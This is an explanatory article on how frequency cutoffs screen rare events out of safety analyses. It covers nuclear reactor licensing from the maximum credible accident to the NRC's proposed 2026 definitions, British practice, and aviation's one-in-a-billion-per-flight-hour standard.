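# Frequency cutoffs that screen rare events out of safety analyses

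## What a frequency cutoff does in a safety analysis

A frequency cutoff is a rate below which safety analysts drop an event from an analysis or analyse it less strictly. Engineers and regulators use cutoffs for nuclear power stations, aircraft, chemical works and other systems where a rare accident could kill many people. Many nuclear and industrial analysts use a cutoff of one in a million per year, while aviation analysts use about one in a billion per flight hour. Cutoffs save effort, since nobody can study every possible accident. They also determine which accidents nobody will study closely, and analysts usually make that choice early, from a rough estimate.

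### Basic terms

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase, which somebody could slip on. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so wet stairs pose more risk in a busy station than in an empty house.

An initiating event is the first failure or outside shock that can start an accident. In its 2013 glossary of risk terms, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses earthquakes to distinguish initiating events from hazards. Earthquakes are the hazard, and the initiating event is the loss of a plant's outside power supply, which analysts typically assume after a strong earthquake.

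An event sequence is an initiating event together with the later failures and successes that lead to one outcome. NRC illustrates it with a parachute jump, which is the initiating event. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it fails and the reserve opens, the jumper also lands safely. If both fail, the jumper dies. A diagram of these three sequences is called an event tree. Suppose the main parachute fails once in 1,000 jumps and the reserve fails once in every 1,000 times a jumper needs it. The fatal sequence then has a probability of one in a million per jump, provided that whatever makes the main parachute fail does not also make the reserve fail.

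In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the possible event sequences for a whole installation and estimate the frequency and consequences of each. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft manual for oil drilling, works through the example of a "well kick", in which fluid from the surrounding rock pushes into the well. The crew must notice the kick before the fluid reaches the blowout preventer, the equipment that can seal the well. The preventer must then close around the drill pipe, and a valve must stop the flow inside the pipe. If these steps fail, a remotely operated vehicle may still shut the well, or engineers may have to cap it or drill a relief well. The longer the delay, the larger the spill. Analysts break each step down into component failures until they reach parts with usable failure data.

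Data on individual failures are often good. The essay *Science and Its Limits* lists typical links in a reactor accident, such as a pump that fails to start or an operator who confuses an "on" signal with an "off" signal, and notes that enough valves have run for enough years to give fair estimates of how often they fail. The essay's reservation is that analysts can never be certain they have found every relevant accident sequence.

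A safety case is the document, or set of documents, in which an operator argues that an installation is safe enough. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a new edition now out for consultation, describes it as a structured argument that runs from claims through arguments to evidence. For a chemical tank, the claim might be that the tank will not overfill. The argument would be that two independent sensors each shut the inlet valve, and the evidence would be the test records for the sensors and the valve. A PRA can supply part of the evidence, but Cross and Youngblood point out that nobody can prove that the risk of a complex real system is below a given threshold. They therefore want the safety case to include tests, operating experience and commitments to keep learning from near misses.

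### One event through a screen

Screening is the early step in which analysts decide which events to analyse further. In an invented example, an analyst is assessing a tank of liquefied ammonia on the edge of a town, and the site's rule is to drop any event with a frequency below one in a million per year.

The analyst first defines the event, a light aircraft crashing into the tank, and then estimates its frequency. Suppose that light aircraft in the region crash at a rate of one per 10,000 square kilometres per year, and that the tank has a target area of 0.002 square kilometres, including the ground across which a wreck could skid into it. Multiplying the two gives 0.0000002 per year, or one in five million. That is a fifth of the cutoff, so the analyst records the estimate and drops the event without working out how much ammonia would escape or how far the cloud would drift.

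Suppose that a flying school opens nearby and the local crash rate rises twentyfold. The estimate becomes four in a million per year, so the event stays in the analysis. The analyst draws an event tree and judges that half of all impacts would puncture the tank, and that the water sprays meant to catch the gas would fail one time in ten. The worst sequence has a frequency of 4 in a million × 0.5 × 0.1, which is again one in five million per year. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the site's cutoff applies to complete sequences, in which case the analysis may stop here, or to initiating events, in which case it must continue.

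Neither comparison used the town's population. A cutoff based only on frequency gives the same result for a puncture that would kill two people as for an equally likely one that would kill two thousand.

### Three uses of a cutoff

People use frequency cutoffs to leave an event out of a safety analysis, to analyze it in less detail, or to declare its risk acceptable after analysis. These three decisions need different justifications.

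An analyst can use a cutoff to leave an event out, as the analyst did before the flying school opened. NRC gives aircraft impacts, meteor strikes and very large earthquakes as examples of rare initiating events that analysts generally screen from a reactor PRA. The rules can be stricter than a single number, so that a low frequency is not enough to screen out some of the worst accidents. Under the US industry standard that NRC cites, an analyst may, for instance, drop an initiating event with a frequency below one in ten million per year, but only if it does not involve a rupture of the reactor vessel or a path for radioactive material around the containment building.

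A cutoff can move rarer events to a lighter analysis while keeping them in the safety case. ONR's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), written for the regulator's inspectors, reserves the strictest method for initiating faults that have a frequency above one in 100,000 per year and would have serious radiological consequences if nothing acted to limit them. For those faults, the analyst assumes that a safety measure fails where the failure would do the most harm, does not rely on ordinary equipment that might help, and errs on the side of pessimism where the physics is uncertain. ONR limits the method to this range so that the constraints on building and running a plant are not "unduly onerous". Operators examine rarer faults through probabilistic analysis and separate studies of severe accidents. Reactor licensing categorises events in a similar way.

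The NRC uses "screening" to mean either removing an event from the analysis or handling it with less detailed, usually pessimistic, methods. Readers who know only that an analyst "screened" an event cannot tell whether anyone looked at its consequences.

Analysts decide whether a risk is acceptable at the end of a safety analysis. British practice divides risk into three regions. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual boundaries for one person's yearly risk of death. A risk above one in 10,000 is intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these boundaries, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting every further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the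 benefit. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is clearly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, allows an operator whose risks fall in the lowest region to rely on codes, standards and good practice, but the operator must still show that these are up to date and relevant to the operation. HSE has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

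A screening cutoff and a threshold for acceptable risk can be the same number, and official texts sometimes confuse the two. DOE's *Frequency Screening Guidelines* (1996), part of a US Department of Energy standard on aircraft crashes into its facilities, set a cutoff of one in a million per year and give "efficient resource allocation" as the main purpose. They also describe the dropped scenarios as "safe enough" and place them in a region of "risk acceptance". Saving resources is a good reason to stop analysing, but calling a scenario "safe enough" is a judgement about risk. An analyst who stops before estimating the consequences can support that judgement only by assuming that no consequence could matter at that frequency. DOE does qualify the phrase by adding "for the purpose of this standard", and reviewers may still evaluate the scenarios.

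### Frequency, probability and units

NRC defines frequency as the expected number of occurrences per unit of time. Probability has no unit and runs from 0 to 1. A street with three power cuts a year has a frequency of 3 per year, and no probability can equal 3. If events strike at random with a constant frequency f, the probability of at least one in a period t is

P = 1 − e^(−f × t)

When f × t is small, P almost equals f × t, so confusing frequency with probability often does no harm for rare events over short periods, but it does over long ones. An event with a frequency of one in 100 per year has a probability of about 1% in any one year and about 33% over a plant's 40-year life.

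Analysts can use the same formula to test a frequency against experience. *Science and Its Limits* considers a proposed rate of one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one calendar year of one reactor's life). At that rate, the chance of no melt in 1,500 reactor-years would be only about 22%.

Confusing units of time causes larger errors. A year has 8,760 hours, so one in a billion per hour is about 9 in a million per year of continuous operation. That is nearly nine times as frequent as one in a million per year, although "one in a billion" sounds a thousand times stricter. The yearly frequency also depends on how many hours the equipment runs and how many copies of it exist, as these conversions of one in a billion per hour show (the flying hours and fleet size are invented).

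| What is running | Expected events per year | Roughly one event in |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, continuously | 8.8 in a million | 114,000 years |
| One aircraft, 3,000 hours a year | 3 in a million | 330,000 years |
| 1,000 such aircraft | 3 in 1,000 | 330 years |

The same is true of figures per facility. An accident expected once in a million years at one reactor is expected once in 2,500 years across 400 similar reactors. A plant manager may reasonably use the figure for the reactor, while a national government may reasonably use the one for the fleet.

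"One in a million" is especially easy to misread because people also use it for risks to individuals. DOE supports its cutoff partly by noting that the US Food and Drug Administration treated a one-in-a-million chance of developing cancer as safe enough, but the two figures measure different risks. The FDA figure is the probability that a person becomes ill, while the cutoff in the standard is the yearly frequency of a crash at a building, which might harm nobody or many people.

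Risk consultants Stanley and colleagues report finding such mistakes in real industrial studies. One mistake was to argue that if a risk of one in 100,000 per year is tolerable for one person, the tolerable risk for ten people must be one in a million. The limit for an individual does not change with the number of others in danger. It also covers everything that could kill that person, so an analyst cannot apply it unchanged to a single accident scenario.

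In the ammonia tank example, suppose the town has 1,000 residents and a release has a frequency of one in a million per year. A release that would kill one resident at random adds one in a billion per year to each resident's risk of death, while one that would kill everyone adds one in a million. Measures of "societal risk" are meant to capture this difference by combining an accident's frequency with the number of deaths. Under the British benchmark that Stanley and colleagues cite, an accident with 50 or more deaths is intolerable if its frequency exceeds one in 5,000 per year.

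### The case for having cutoffs

The list of conceivable accidents has no natural end. A system with only 20 components, each of which either works or fails, has more than a million possible combinations of failures, even before counting weather, fire or human error. Without a rule for stopping, an analyst would never finish, and the operator would never learn which components to replace.

The goal cannot be zero risk. DOE argues that some risk always remains unless an activity ends, and that ending it can even raise the total risk by moving the danger elsewhere. Regulators therefore want more effort to go to greater risks. ONR calls this a graded approach, in which the detail of a safety case matches the significance of the risks.

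History gives the argument some support. For many years, thinking about reactor safety centred on the sudden rupture of a large coolant pipe. According to Cross and Youngblood, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large quantitative risk analysis, indicated that most of the risk came from much more ordinary disturbances. These were less severe but far more frequent, and each required the safety systems to work. Attention to one dramatic accident had drawn work away from likelier ones. Preventing this is the best practical reason for cutoffs, and a strong one, because time spent analysing a meteor strike can't be spent on a pump that fails every few years.

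But engineers discovered which sequences were important only through a broad analysis that included ones that seemed remote. Cross and Youngblood want a risk model to cover a comprehensive set of scenarios, including some more severe than the designers considered. ONR also lets its inspectors concentrate on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

The resource argument also depends on having a good enough frequency estimate before the detailed work begins. Cross and Youngblood warn that quick judgements of probability are unreliable, and that even for moderately complex systems, people cannot practically evaluate accidents with several failures without building an explicit model and running it on a computer. A quick screen is more reliable for a single, well-recorded event, such as a light aircraft crash, than for a combination of failures that nobody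 has yet modelled.

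## How reactor licensing sorts events by frequency

Long before anyone could estimate how often reactor accidents would happen, US regulators divided them into those a plant must withstand and those it need not. At first they relied on engineers' judgement of which accidents were "credible". They began using frequencies later, and the NRC did not propose defining design basis and beyond-design-basis events in its main licensing rules, with a frequency to separate them, until July 2026.

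### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated civilian reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, had almost no operating record for estimating accident frequencies. Its staff instead asked applicants to identify the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they considered believable for the design, and to show that it would not endanger people outside the site fence.

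The AEC's 1962 siting rule formalized the procedure. An applicant assumed a large release of radioactive material from the fuel into the containment building, then calculated how much would leak out and what dose a person standing at the edge of the site would receive in two hours. The whole-body dose could not exceed 25 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in 80 years.

For a water-cooled reactor, applicants usually assumed that the accident began with the sudden rupture of the largest coolant pipe. They assumed a release comparable to that from a melted core, but also that the containment building stayed intact and leaked slowly. An accident that broke the building open did not count as credible, so applicants did not have to calculate the dose from it to get a licence. The AEC knew that such an accident could be very bad. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory had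 estimated for the agency that a large release about 30 miles from a city could kill up to 3,400 people.

### Class 9 accidents

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their major decisions, including reactor licences. In December 1971 the AEC proposed an annex to its rules that specified which accidents applicants should cover. It sorted accidents into nine classes by severity, starting with trivial incidents in Class 1. Class 8 contained the accidents that engineers tested the plant's design against, such as a large pipe break. Class 9 contained successive failures more severe than those the safety systems were meant to handle.

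The AEC accepted that Class 9 accidents could have severe consequences, but it considered them so improbable that their environmental risk was extremely low, and it therefore did not require applicants to discuss them. The annex gave no frequency for Class 9. It classified accidents as Class 9 because they were worse than the design basis, and the AEC then treated the whole class as improbable. The annex never became a final rule, but AEC staff, and later NRC staff, followed it through most of the 1970s.

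An accident can be worse than the design basis without being rare. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one every 200 years across 100 reactors. The study predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, but the per-reactor frequency is still 50 times the cutoff of one in a million per year that many analysts use.

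### Three Mile Island and the policy of 1980

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Such interruptions were fairly common. The reactor shut down as it should, but a relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to believe it had closed. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

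None of these failures was extraordinary by itself, but together they exceeded the design basis. In August 1979, the NRC staff told a licensing board that the accident belonged in Class 9.

The NRC withdrew the annex in a policy statement published on 13 June 1980. Environmental statements now had to consider accident sequences at the particular site, including those that melt the core, and give about equal attention to the probability of a release and the probability of its consequences. The Commission added that the change did not show a lack of confidence in its earlier conclusions and was no reason to reopen old cases without special circumstances. Commissioners Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford objected to that passage because they thought it inconsistent with an even-handed reappraisal of a position they called erroneous.

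The new policy changed what environmental reviewers had to describe, but core melts were still not design basis events, so a plant's safety systems did not have to cope with them. The NRC wrote separate rules for a few severe events, such as the loss of all alternating-current power and failure to shut down, and people in the industry came to call such events "beyond design basis".

### What depends on the category

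*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's proposed rule of July 2026, explains that US regulations use design basis events to identify "safety-related" equipment. The owner must buy and maintain such equipment under a strict quality assurance programme, show that it would work in accident conditions, and follow industry codes. If a pump is safety-related only because of one design basis event, and that event is removed from the design basis, the owner may be able to treat the pump as ordinary equipment.

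The regulations that use the term "design basis event" for this purpose do not define it. A rule on electrical equipment does, but its definition does not explicitly apply elsewhere. Reviewers have traditionally taken the events from a chapter of the Standard Review Plan, the NRC's handbook for its staff. The list is based on judgement and on experience with large water-cooled reactors, and it works well for plants of that kind. For other designs, applicants and reviewers have spent a lot of time debating which events apply and whether the applicant needs an exemption.

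### The Licensing Modernization Project

In the 2010s, a group of companies led by the utility Southern Company, with support from the Department of Energy, developed a method for choosing events that would work for any type of reactor, in an effort called the Licensing Modernization Project. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, published the project's guideline in 2019 as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development*, which engineers call NEI 18-04. The NRC endorsed the method in June 2020 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant.

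An applicant who uses the method builds a PRA, groups similar event sequences into families, and sorts the families by their mean frequency.

| Category | Mean frequency per plant-year | Dose target at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 1 in 100 or more | Up to 1 rem |
| Design basis event | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 rem, rising to 25 rem |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10 million | 25 rem, rising to 750 rem |
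| No category | Below 5 in 10 million | None |

Frequencies are measured per plant-year because a plant may contain several reactors. If a certain accident has a frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year at each of 12 small reactors, its frequency for the whole plant is 2.4 in 10,000 per year, which makes the accident a design basis event.

The target allows a higher dose as the frequency falls, but not in proportion. At a frequency of one in 100 per year, a dose of 1 rem gives an expected dose of 0.01 rem per year. At 5 in 10 million per year, a dose of 750 rem, which would usually be fatal, gives an expected dose of about 0.0004 rem per year. By expected dose, the target is about 27 times stricter for the rarest sequences than for those at the top of the design basis band. Unlike a pure frequency cutoff, the target accounts for the severity of the outcome.

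For a design basis event, the applicant first makes a realistic estimate of the dose, including its uncertainty. The applicant then repeats the calculation with conservative methods, assuming that only safety-related equipment works, and must show that the dose stays within 25 rem. For a beyond-design-basis event, the applicant uses realistic methods throughout and can count on any equipment that would probably be working. These rarer events still influence the design. If a very harmful sequence stays out of the design basis band only because a particular valve is reliable, the applicant may have to treat that valve as safety-related.

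The method also gives some protection against uncertain estimates. If the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a sequence's estimated frequency crosses a category boundary, the applicant evaluates the sequence in both categories. The applicant drops a sequence from the table only if the 95th percentile, not just the mean, is below 5 in 10 million per year. A poorly understood sequence is therefore harder to drop than a well understood one with the same mean.

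Event sequences below the lowest frequency cutoff have no dose target of their own, but they stay in the PRA. The applicant checks them for cliff-edge effects, in which a small step past a limit causes a large jump in harm, and considers them when judging the plant's defence in depth.

The lowest frequency cutoff has the same value as one of the NRC's safety goals. In 1986 the NRC set the goal that, for people living near a reactor, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million per year. A sequence rarer than this could not exceed the goal by itself, even if it were certain to kill everybody nearby. This justifies the cutoff better than choosing a round number would, but only for individual risk from one sequence at a time. Several such sequences together could exceed the goal, and the goal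 does not cover contaminated land or the total number of deaths.

### Part 53

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations gives applicants with any type of reactor an alternative to the older licensing rules. The NRC published the final rule on 30 March 2026. In its October 2024 proposal, the NRC had sorted event sequences into "anticipated", "unlikely" and "very unlikely", much as the Licensing Modernization Project does. It defined these bands in words and left the numbers to guidance and the applicant's own analysis. An anticipated sequence, for example, was one that an operator should expect at least once in the plant's life.

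Less than four months after publishing Part 53, the NRC proposed further changes to it in the July package.

### The proposed rule of July 2026

Every power reactor now operating in the United States has a licence under Part 50 or Part 52, two older sets of rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC published its response on 16 July 2026, in a package that also covers siting, construction, quality assurance and emergency planning.

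The package would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to Part 50 and assign events to these categories by the frequency of the initiating event. The cutoffs are in a draft guide, DG-1454. NRC staff explained them to the agency's independent safety advisers on 8 July (NRC, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026) and gave more detail about the methods in slides for a public meeting on 5 August (NRC, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 2026).

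An initiating event with a frequency of at least once per 10,000 years would be a design basis event. The applicant would still analyse it by the traditional conservative methods.

An event with a frequency between one in 10,000 and one in a million per year would be a beyond-design-basis event. The applicant could assume realistic conditions and could assume that all equipment works unless the event itself disables it. Best-estimate calculations would be acceptable if the applicant also evaluated the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. These requirements would be much looser than the traditional methods, which require an applicant to assume that something else fails as well.

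An event with a frequency below one in a million per year would get "no regulatory treatment". The applicant would not have to analyse its consequences, even by lighter methods, or check for cliff-edge effects. NRC acknowledges that the new definition could exclude some events as "non-credible" if no other regulation specifically covers them. NEI 18-04 also has a minimum frequency threshold, but it is lower, and events below it stay in the analysis.

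The draft guide would also use criteria other than frequency to identify design basis events. According to NRC staff, it includes any single control input by an operator, or any single control-system failure, that could disturb the plant and lead to an undesirable state. In limited cases, an applicant would treat an initiating event and one further independent failure as one design basis event. Events that have their own rules, such as a total loss of alternating-current power, would remain under those rules.

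Applicants would still have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel and test the containment and other safety features against it. Kevin Coyne of the NRC told the committee that such a release would remain a design basis event even if the accidents that could cause it were rarer than the threshold. The requirement goes back to the maximum credible accident. It does not depend on how the release begins, so it protects against accident sequences that analysts have missed or underestimated.

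New applications under Parts 50 and 52 would have to use the definitions starting 180 days after a final rule took effect. Existing plants could choose to adopt them, but the staff intend for any owner who does so to adopt the whole approach, including any events that become more important under it.

### Which events would move

The NRC staff tested the thresholds against operating records and an existing risk study. Coyne told the committee that most events on the traditional list would keep their current classification for today's plants. Control rod ejection is one of the events that would probably drop out of the design basis. In this accident, a broken housing lets the reactor's pressure push a rod out of the core, and the power surges. Another part of the package would delete the explicit requirement to evaluate rod ejection and rod drop accidents and let applicants propose a different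 accident to test the control of the reactor's power.

The proposed threshold would add some events to the design basis. The loss of an important electrical distribution board, or "bus", happens around once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as the threshold, but is not on the traditional list. Coyne thought such a failure would be difficult to handle as a design basis event at an operating plant, but easier in a newer design that relies less on powered equipment. This is a point in favour of using frequencies, because a threshold based on operating experience can identify events missing from the traditional list as well as remove events from it.

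The large pipe rupture, the classic maximum credible accident, has its own rule, and the new definitions would not change its classification. However, the same package would offer an optional rule that divides pipe breaks at a "transition break size". The NRC considers larger breaks rare enough to justify more flexible requirements, and the plant owner could count on some equipment that is not safety-related. In exchange, the owner would have to inspect the larger pipes periodically for degradation that could undermine the basis for the dividing line, and report the results. No comparable requirement applies to an event that falls below one in a million per year under the general definitions, although wear and changes at the plant could raise its frequency too.

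### Initiating events or whole sequences

Whether a cutoff applies to initiating events or to event sequences can matter more than the cutoff's value. In an invented example, a cooling pipe leaks once every 200 years on average. The main backup system fails one in every 100 times it is needed, and a second backup fails one in every 200 times, independently of the first.

Under NEI 18-04, the applicant classifies each outcome separately. A leak followed by successful cooling has a frequency of about 5 in 1,000 per year and is a design basis event. If the main backup fails, the frequency is 5 in 100,000 per year, and the sequence is a beyond-design-basis event. If both backups fail, the frequency is 2.5 in 10 million per year, which is below the lowest cutoff. Under the 2026 proposal, the applicant considers only the frequency of the leak itself. Because that is higher than one in 10,000 per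 year, the leak is a design basis event and gets conservative analysis, however reliable the backups are.

Sorting by initiating event is more cautious here because a low estimate of the chance that the backups fail cannot remove the leak from the design basis. The same would have been true of the ordinary loss of feedwater that began the Three Mile Island accident, which later failures made severe. But analyzing the initiating event conservatively does not necessarily cover the sequence that does the damage. Analysts traditionally assume the worst single failure of safety equipment, but at Three Mile Island a stuck valve, a misleading light and several mistaken decisions coincided.

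The result is different for an initiating event that leads directly to a severe accident. Suppose a reactor vessel ruptures with a frequency of 8 in 10 million per year, and no safety system can then prevent a large release. NEI 18-04 would classify this as a beyond-design-basis event and call for comparing the dose with a target. Because the event is slightly rarer than one in a million per year, the proposed guide would leave it untreated unless another rule covered it. Under the US industry standard for PRA, by contrast, an analyst cannot screen out a vessel rupture based on low frequency alone.

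The NRC uses initiating events because good data on them are easier to find and because it did not want to add a burden for applicants. To work out the frequency of a sequence, an applicant usually needs a full risk assessment or something similar, which Part 50 does not currently require for this purpose. Applicants who prefer to work with sequences and consequences can use other frameworks.

This saves effort, but the applicant still uses some judgement in defining an event. "A break in a cooling pipe" might have a frequency of 2 in 10,000 per year. If the applicant divides that frequency equally among ten sections of pipe, a break in each section has a frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, which is below the design basis line. The draft guide is meant to prevent such results by describing acceptable ways to identify and group initiating events.

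### The case for the proposal and the doubts about it

Supporters of the rule emphasise speed and predictability. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying the rule removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Mike Franovich, a senior NRC manager, told the safety advisers that the agency and applicants now spend a lot of time inefficiently debating exemptions. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which covers far more than the event definitions, would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting.

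The complaint about the old list is fair. A list based on one type of reactor can require designers of another type to study accidents that hardly apply to it, while leaving out some that do. Realistic analysis of rare events is also a reasonable use of limited effort. The proposal goes further than the 1971 annex because it keeps a formal category for events beyond the design basis and requires applicants to analyse them.

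The thresholds are less clearly "determinate". NRC staff put the numbers in the guide rather than the rule so that applicants could propose their own with a justification. Coyne called the approach very flexible and told the committee that applicants could even propose definitions that eliminate events with separate rules, which the NRC would then review on their merits. An applicant with an unusual design may need that freedom, but two plants could then have different cutoffs, and reviewers would again have to argue about where the line belongs.

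Members of the advisory committee, speaking for themselves, had doubts about how people would use the numbers. Robert Martin worried that an applicant could deal with a failure to shut down by showing that its calculated frequency fell below the threshold for a credible event, and that the safety assessment would become "a checkbox". He pointed out that the original requirements were a response to large uncertainties. Jacqueline Tulip of the NRC replied that the proposal would not remove those requirements, although such a calculation might support a request for an exemption. Thomas Roberts raised the opposite concern, that a cutoff of one in a million per year could bring in more scenarios than current practice does, because applicants already seek exemptions from the same requirements based on a frequency of one in 100,000 per year.

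"Data-backed" also needs some qualification. Balch & Bingham put the operating experience behind the proposal at almost 4,000 reactor-years. That is plenty for the loss of an electrical bus, which at one in 1,000 per year should have happened about four times in that period. It is much less useful near the thresholds. The chance of seeing an event even once in 4,000 reactor-years is about 33% if its frequency is one in 10,000 per year, and 0.4% if its frequency is one in a million per year. An applicant who wants to place an event below the lowest threshold will therefore need a model as well as operating data, even without a full PRA.

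The attorneys general of 11 states want the NRC to withdraw the whole proposal. They argue in *Comments of the Attorneys General of Illinois, California, New Mexico, Washington, Colorado* (2026) that the comment period was unlawfully short for such a complex package, which overlapped with three other major proposals. The NRC allowed 46 days and refused every request for more, though it had allowed 120 days for Part 53. The states also object to letting companies build more of a plant before the NRC has reviewed it. Illinois, which has 11 operating reactors, supports modernising the rules but wants independent oversight to remain strong.

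The comment period ended on 31 August, and NRC slides estimated December 2026 for the final rule. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. That was a different rule, which lets applicants reuse evidence from government reactor programmes, so the event definitions were still a proposal then.

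### A comparison with Britain

ONR's general cutoff for strict analysis of initiating faults with serious consequences is one in 100,000 per year, a tenth of the proposed American cutoff. For natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, where data on extremes are poor, ONR uses one in 10,000 per year and expects a conservative estimate.

| Scheme | What the analyst sorts | Strict analysis down to | Below that |
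|---|---|---|---|
| NEI 18-04 | Event sequences, per plant-year | 1 in 10,000 | Realistic analysis to 5 in 10 million, then checks for cliff edges |
| US draft guide, 2026 | Initiating events, per year | 1 in 10,000 | Realistic analysis to 1 in a million, then no treatment |
| ONR | Initiating faults, per year | 1 in 100,000 (natural hazards 1 in 10,000) | Probabilistic analysis and severe accident studies |

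If an equipment fault with a frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year could cause a serious release, a British operator would have to show by conservative methods that the plant can withstand it. An American applicant following the draft guide could use realistic assumptions and count on equipment that is not safety-related. The British plant would probably cost more as a result, but it would have more margin if the true frequency were ten times the estimate.

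## Aviation's one-in-a-billion threshold

Aircraft designers must demonstrate that catastrophic failures are rare before a regulator will approve a design, whereas reactor analysts can use a low frequency as a reason to study an event less closely. The designers must look for every failure condition that could destroy the aircraft and show that each one is "extremely improbable", which in numerical terms means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies this standard to the systems of large passenger aircraft, such as the flight controls and the electrical supply, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies nearly the same one.

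A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, together with the failures or errors that cause it. Losing all the flight displays in cloud is one failure condition, no matter how many faults could lead to it.

### Where the number comes from

The number goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators had to write safety standards for a supersonic airliner with unusually complex systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance that engineers call AC 25.1309-1B, includes a history of their reasoning:

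1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems, which is one per 10 million flight hours. The regulators made this the limit for all catastrophic system failures combined.
3. To check the combined figure, a manufacturer would have had to analyse and add up every hazard on the aircraft, which the regulators found onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion per flight hour.

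FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, gives a slightly different history, starting from about four accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. Attributing 10% of these to systems gives four per 10 million hours, which regulators tightened to one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer than old ones. Dividing this by 100 conditions, as in the first history, gives one in a billion. The two histories reach the same number from accident rates that differ by a factor of four, so the accident record determined only the threshold's rough scale.

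The weakest step is the assumption that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If it had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents as often as all causes together did in the British estimate.

| Catastrophic conditions | Limit for each, per flight hour | All systems combined, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
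| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet. That fits the FAA's qualitative definition of an extremely improbable condition as one not expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. But 100 such conditions would cause about nine accidents, and 1,000 would cause about 90.

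These totals assume that every condition is at its limit, and many could be much rarer. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with the other safeguards in its guidance, have had an acceptable service record. That record is better evidence for the number than the original derivation, but it cannot separate the number's contribution to safety from that of the other safeguards.

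### Severity decides how rare a failure must be

Designers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does, ask what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned, and classify each resulting failure condition by its effects. The class determines the highest probability the FAA allows for that condition.

| Class | Typical effects | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
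|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

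The word "about" allows some leeway because data on component failures are imprecise. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit.

The most severe category on the scale is "catastrophic", which the FAA defines for this purpose as two or more deaths. A failure that would kill three people therefore has the same numerical limit as one that would kill 400. Aviation's scheme is cruder in this respect than NEI 18-04, the reactor guideline that sets a dose target for each frequency.

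The class also determines how much analysis the designers must do. For a minor condition, they can usually review the design and installation and record the result. For a catastrophic condition, they normally need a detailed analysis that combines engineering judgement with calculation, although the FAA may accept judgement alone for a simple system that closely resembles one with a good record. Matching the analysis to the class saves effort, as a reactor cutoff does, but aircraft designers sort conditions by harm before they estimate probability.

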